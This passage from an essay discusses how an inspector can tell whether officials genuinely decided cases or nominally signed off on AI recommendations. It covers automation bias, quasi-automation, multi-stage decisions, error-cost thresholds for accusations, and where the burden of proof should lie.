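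The objection has some force against inspectors who are stricter with AI than with people. A minister who signs a stack of orders unread is also giving only a nominal sign-off. In that case, the inspector should report that the civil servants decided, provided they considered the cases.

### When deferring to the AI is the right choice

Another defence of nominal sign-off is that the AI may be better at the job than the person signing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefits office's AI is wrong about 20 of 1,000 files. A conscientious caseworker reviews them all and corrects 10 of those mistakes, but also wrongly changes 3% of the 980 correct recommendations, or about 29. The office then makes 39 wrong decisions instead of 20, so the review leaves claimants worse off overall.

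Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review improves accuracy only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Suppose an AI's recommendations are wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of those errors. To avoid adding more errors than they remove, the reviewer must wrongly change no more than about 1% of the correct recommendations. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.1%, that limit would be about 0.05%.

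There is evidence that people often fail this test. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research showing that people struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and usually make things worse when they depart from it. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates. Many were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. The Swedish caseworkers fit this pattern, since they mostly did worse than an algorithm at deciding who needed help.

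Deferring has drawbacks too. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and became significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. The call workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, corrected many faulty scores. If everyone defers to an AI because it is accurate, nobody will notice when it stops being accurate. An office that defers should therefore keep rechecking a random sample of cases.

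An AI has decided a case if nobody with the power to change the outcome considered the case, even when deferring to the AI produces better decisions. Someone who adopts a policy of always following the AI has made one decision, to delegate, and the AI makes the rest. The policy may be sensible, and the person should answer for it.

A rule may also require human judgment for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone who can respond to unusual circumstances or someone to hold responsible. Two countries that agree to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons may care more about who holds the authority than about who predicts better. The AI's accuracy is therefore a good argument for changing the rule, or for openly automating the decision where the law allows it, but it isn't evidence that an office followed the rule.

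If a manager studied a file, leaned towards approving it, and then refused because the AI had been right in nearly every similar disagreement, the EDPS would probably count the decision as automated. That seems too strict, because she would be treating the AI's record as evidence, much as she might trust a colleague who knows the subject better.

### Quasi-automation, multi-stage decisions and the limits of oversight

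Wagner draws the line according to people's working conditions. He lists seven factors that bear on whether a system is "quasi-automated": the time people have, their qualifications, how much blame they would take for a failure, the support they receive, whether they must adapt to the system, their access to information, and whether they can and regularly do change its decisions.

Wagner's examples include drivers of partly self-driving cars, who typically need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 for adequate control. A driver whom the car alerts two seconds before a crash is legally responsible but can do almost nothing. Wagner also thinks police officers are highly unlikely to ignore tips from software that screens airline passengers, though they may be free to in theory, partly because police use each search to check whether the software works.

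Most of these criteria help an inspector assess a job more than a single decision. A content moderator with five seconds per post may still judge an obvious case properly. Some criteria are also weak on their own. High liability makes Wagner suspect that an organisation may include people mainly to take the blame, but surgeons also have high liability and plainly make decisions. Regular disagreement with the AI is a less useful sign when the AI is rarely wrong.

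Wagner's remedy is more convincing. He proposes applying the rules for full automation to quasi-automation too, so that a company can't avoid them by having a person rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. He hopes that companies would then either stop presenting these decisions as human or give staff the time, training and authority to decide. He also objects to blaming only the human or only the machine, because both contribute to the outcome. In a later editorial, *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) call for designs that go beyond simple "human approval" and let people and systems make up for each other's weaknesses.

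People can also let a machine take the blame for their own decisions. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for obscuring one's own moral responsibility by enlisting a technology to act. Wagner's rubber-stampers do the reverse and take the blame for a machine's decisions. An inspector should watch for both, because an organisation may find it convenient to attribute decisions to a person in one dispute and to the software in another.

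Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, doubt that anyone can draw one clear line under article 22 of the GDPR, because many decisions have several stages. They identify five complications:

- People may review most cases properly while a subset gets no real review, like the recruiter's other 480 applicants.
- It may be unclear which stage is the decision.
- A stage could have a serious effect on someone but turn out not to, as when a filter that can reject applicants lets one through. The law doesn't make clear whether that counts.
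- An early automated stage can rule out some outcomes before any person is involved.
- Concentrating on the last stage can distract from the importance of earlier ones.

They conclude that courts and regulators will struggle to find interpretations that are clear, fair and consistent. Reviewing the paper in Jotwell in 2022, Mireille Hildebrandt called the last complication perhaps the most significant, because earlier automated steps shape the choices that the final decision-maker sees. She also pointed to the then-pending SCHUFA case, in which the EU's highest court has since treated a credit score as a decision in its own right. The UK regulator has since distinguished rejected applicants from those a recruiter considered. Both suggest that the law can deal with some of these complications one at a time.

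An inspector has an easier task than a court here, because an inspector doesn't have to pick one stage as the decision. They can report who ranked the applicants, who chose the cut-off and who read the applications above it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) similarly distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and proposes an auditable chain that records each stage.

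Green makes the more fundamental criticism that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, and that the policies therefore give false reassurance, help to justify flawed algorithms, and shift blame onto junior staff.

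This is a strong argument against relying on human review to catch mistakes, but a weaker one against asking who decided, because judges who override an algorithm badly are still exercising judgment. If Green is right, an office could pass an honest inspection and still treat people unfairly. He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public review and approval. An inspector's findings could supply some of that evidence after the system is in use, but they couldn't replace the decision whether to use it.

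### How sure should an inspector be?

Wherever an inspector draws the line, the evidence will usually show only how likely it is that a sign-off was nominal. How likely it must be before the inspector treats the sign-off as nominal depends on how much harm would come from wrongly dismissing a person's real decision or from missing a nominal one.

Let *p* be the probability that a sign-off was nominal, *F* the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of missing a nominal sign-off. If the inspector makes the accusation, there is a 1 − *p* chance that it is false, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If the inspector says nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Accusing is the better choice when:

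(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), so the inspector should accuse when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The appropriate threshold depends on what will happen after the finding. To take two invented examples, if a false accusation and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%.

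| What follows from the finding | Cost of a false finding | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone rechecks the file | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The applicant gets a new decision | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The caseworker faces discipline | 9 | 1 | 90% |

In the earlier example where 20% of refusals were nominal, a refusal approved very quickly had a 67% chance of being nominal, and one with AI text in the memo had a 75% chance. Either probability would justify giving the applicant a new decision, but not disciplining the caseworker. When the caseworker also couldn't explain the case in an interview, the probability rose to 91%, just above the 90% threshold for discipline. But that figure came from invented ratios, and a small error in any of them could bring it below the threshold. An inspector whose evidence supported only a range, such as 37% to 94%, should look for more evidence before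 accusing anyone.

The formula also shows why a weak sign can be useful. In the office with few nominal sign-offs, a flagged refusal has an 11% chance of having been signed off nominally. That is far too low to justify an accusation, but just above the threshold for rechecking the file.

People will disagree about how serious each kind of error is. A caseworkers' union would probably worry more about false accusations, and refused applicants more about misses. In an arms control agreement, a false accusation might destroy the agreement and a miss might leave a rival's weapons under an AI's control, so governments could argue for almost any threshold. The inspector shouldn't decide alone how to weigh the errors, and whoever writes the rule should set the threshold before anyone sees the evidence.

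### Verdicts, grades and the burden of proof

A verdict of "human" would cover both a case with a 49% chance that the person's role was nominal and one with a 2% chance. It would also hide whether there was good evidence that someone weighed the case or a lack of evidence either way. A yes-or-no verdict does, however, fit the decisions that depend on it, since an applicant either gets a new decision or doesn't, and a law on solely automated decisions either applies or doesn't.

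Graded findings keep that information, but a grade such as "70% AI" can be confusing. It might mean a 70% chance that nobody considered the case, or that the AI did 70% of the work. If a manager reads the file and adopts the AI's reasoning, the decision might score low on the first measure and high on the second. Grades can also let everyone avoid responsibility, since almost any office could describe its decisions as partly human.

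A reasonable compromise is to grade the evidence but keep the consequences yes-or-no. For each important stage, the inspector could find that a person weighed it, that nobody did, or that the records don't settle it, and give a probability where there is enough evidence for one. Each consequence would apply if the finding met its threshold. In the recruiter's case, the inspector might find that a person weighed the top 20 applicants and that nobody weighed the rest.

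Offices may come to prefer a finding that the records are inconclusive, and so keep fewer records. One solution is to make the organisation prove that a person was involved. Courts have traditionally tended to place the burden of proof on the person challenging the decision instead. In the 1938 Kansas City case, the government argued that the agents had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the Secretary had not considered their case. In 1941 the justices assumed that such officials were "men of conscience and intellectual discipline".

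That assumption is easier to defend when human assistants have worked through the evidence than when an AI may have been the only one to read it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default", under which the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own and supervise it accordingly. This is a proposal for good practice, not a legal ruling, but a legislator could turn it into a rule of evidence. The organisation controls the logs and can improve them, while the applicant usually has only a letter.

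Such a rule would wrongly attribute some people's genuine decisions to the AI. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 refusals were nominal and 800 were genuine decisions. Suppose also that the office can produce convincing proof of human involvement for 80% of the genuine decisions and, through false or misleading records, for 10% of the nominal ones. Then 660 refusals would pass, including 20 nominal ones. The rule would presume that the AI made the other 340, although 160 of them (47%) were genuine human decisions.

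Those numbers are tolerable if a failure of proof leads only to a new decision, since 160 applicants would get a second look they didn't strictly need, but not if it leads to discipline, since nearly half the accusations would be false. It therefore makes sense for the organisation to bear the burden of proof when it claims that its decisions were human, and for the inspector to bear it when accusing an individual caseworker. The organisation should also know in advance what it has to record, or offices will be punished for not keeping evidence that nobody had asked for.
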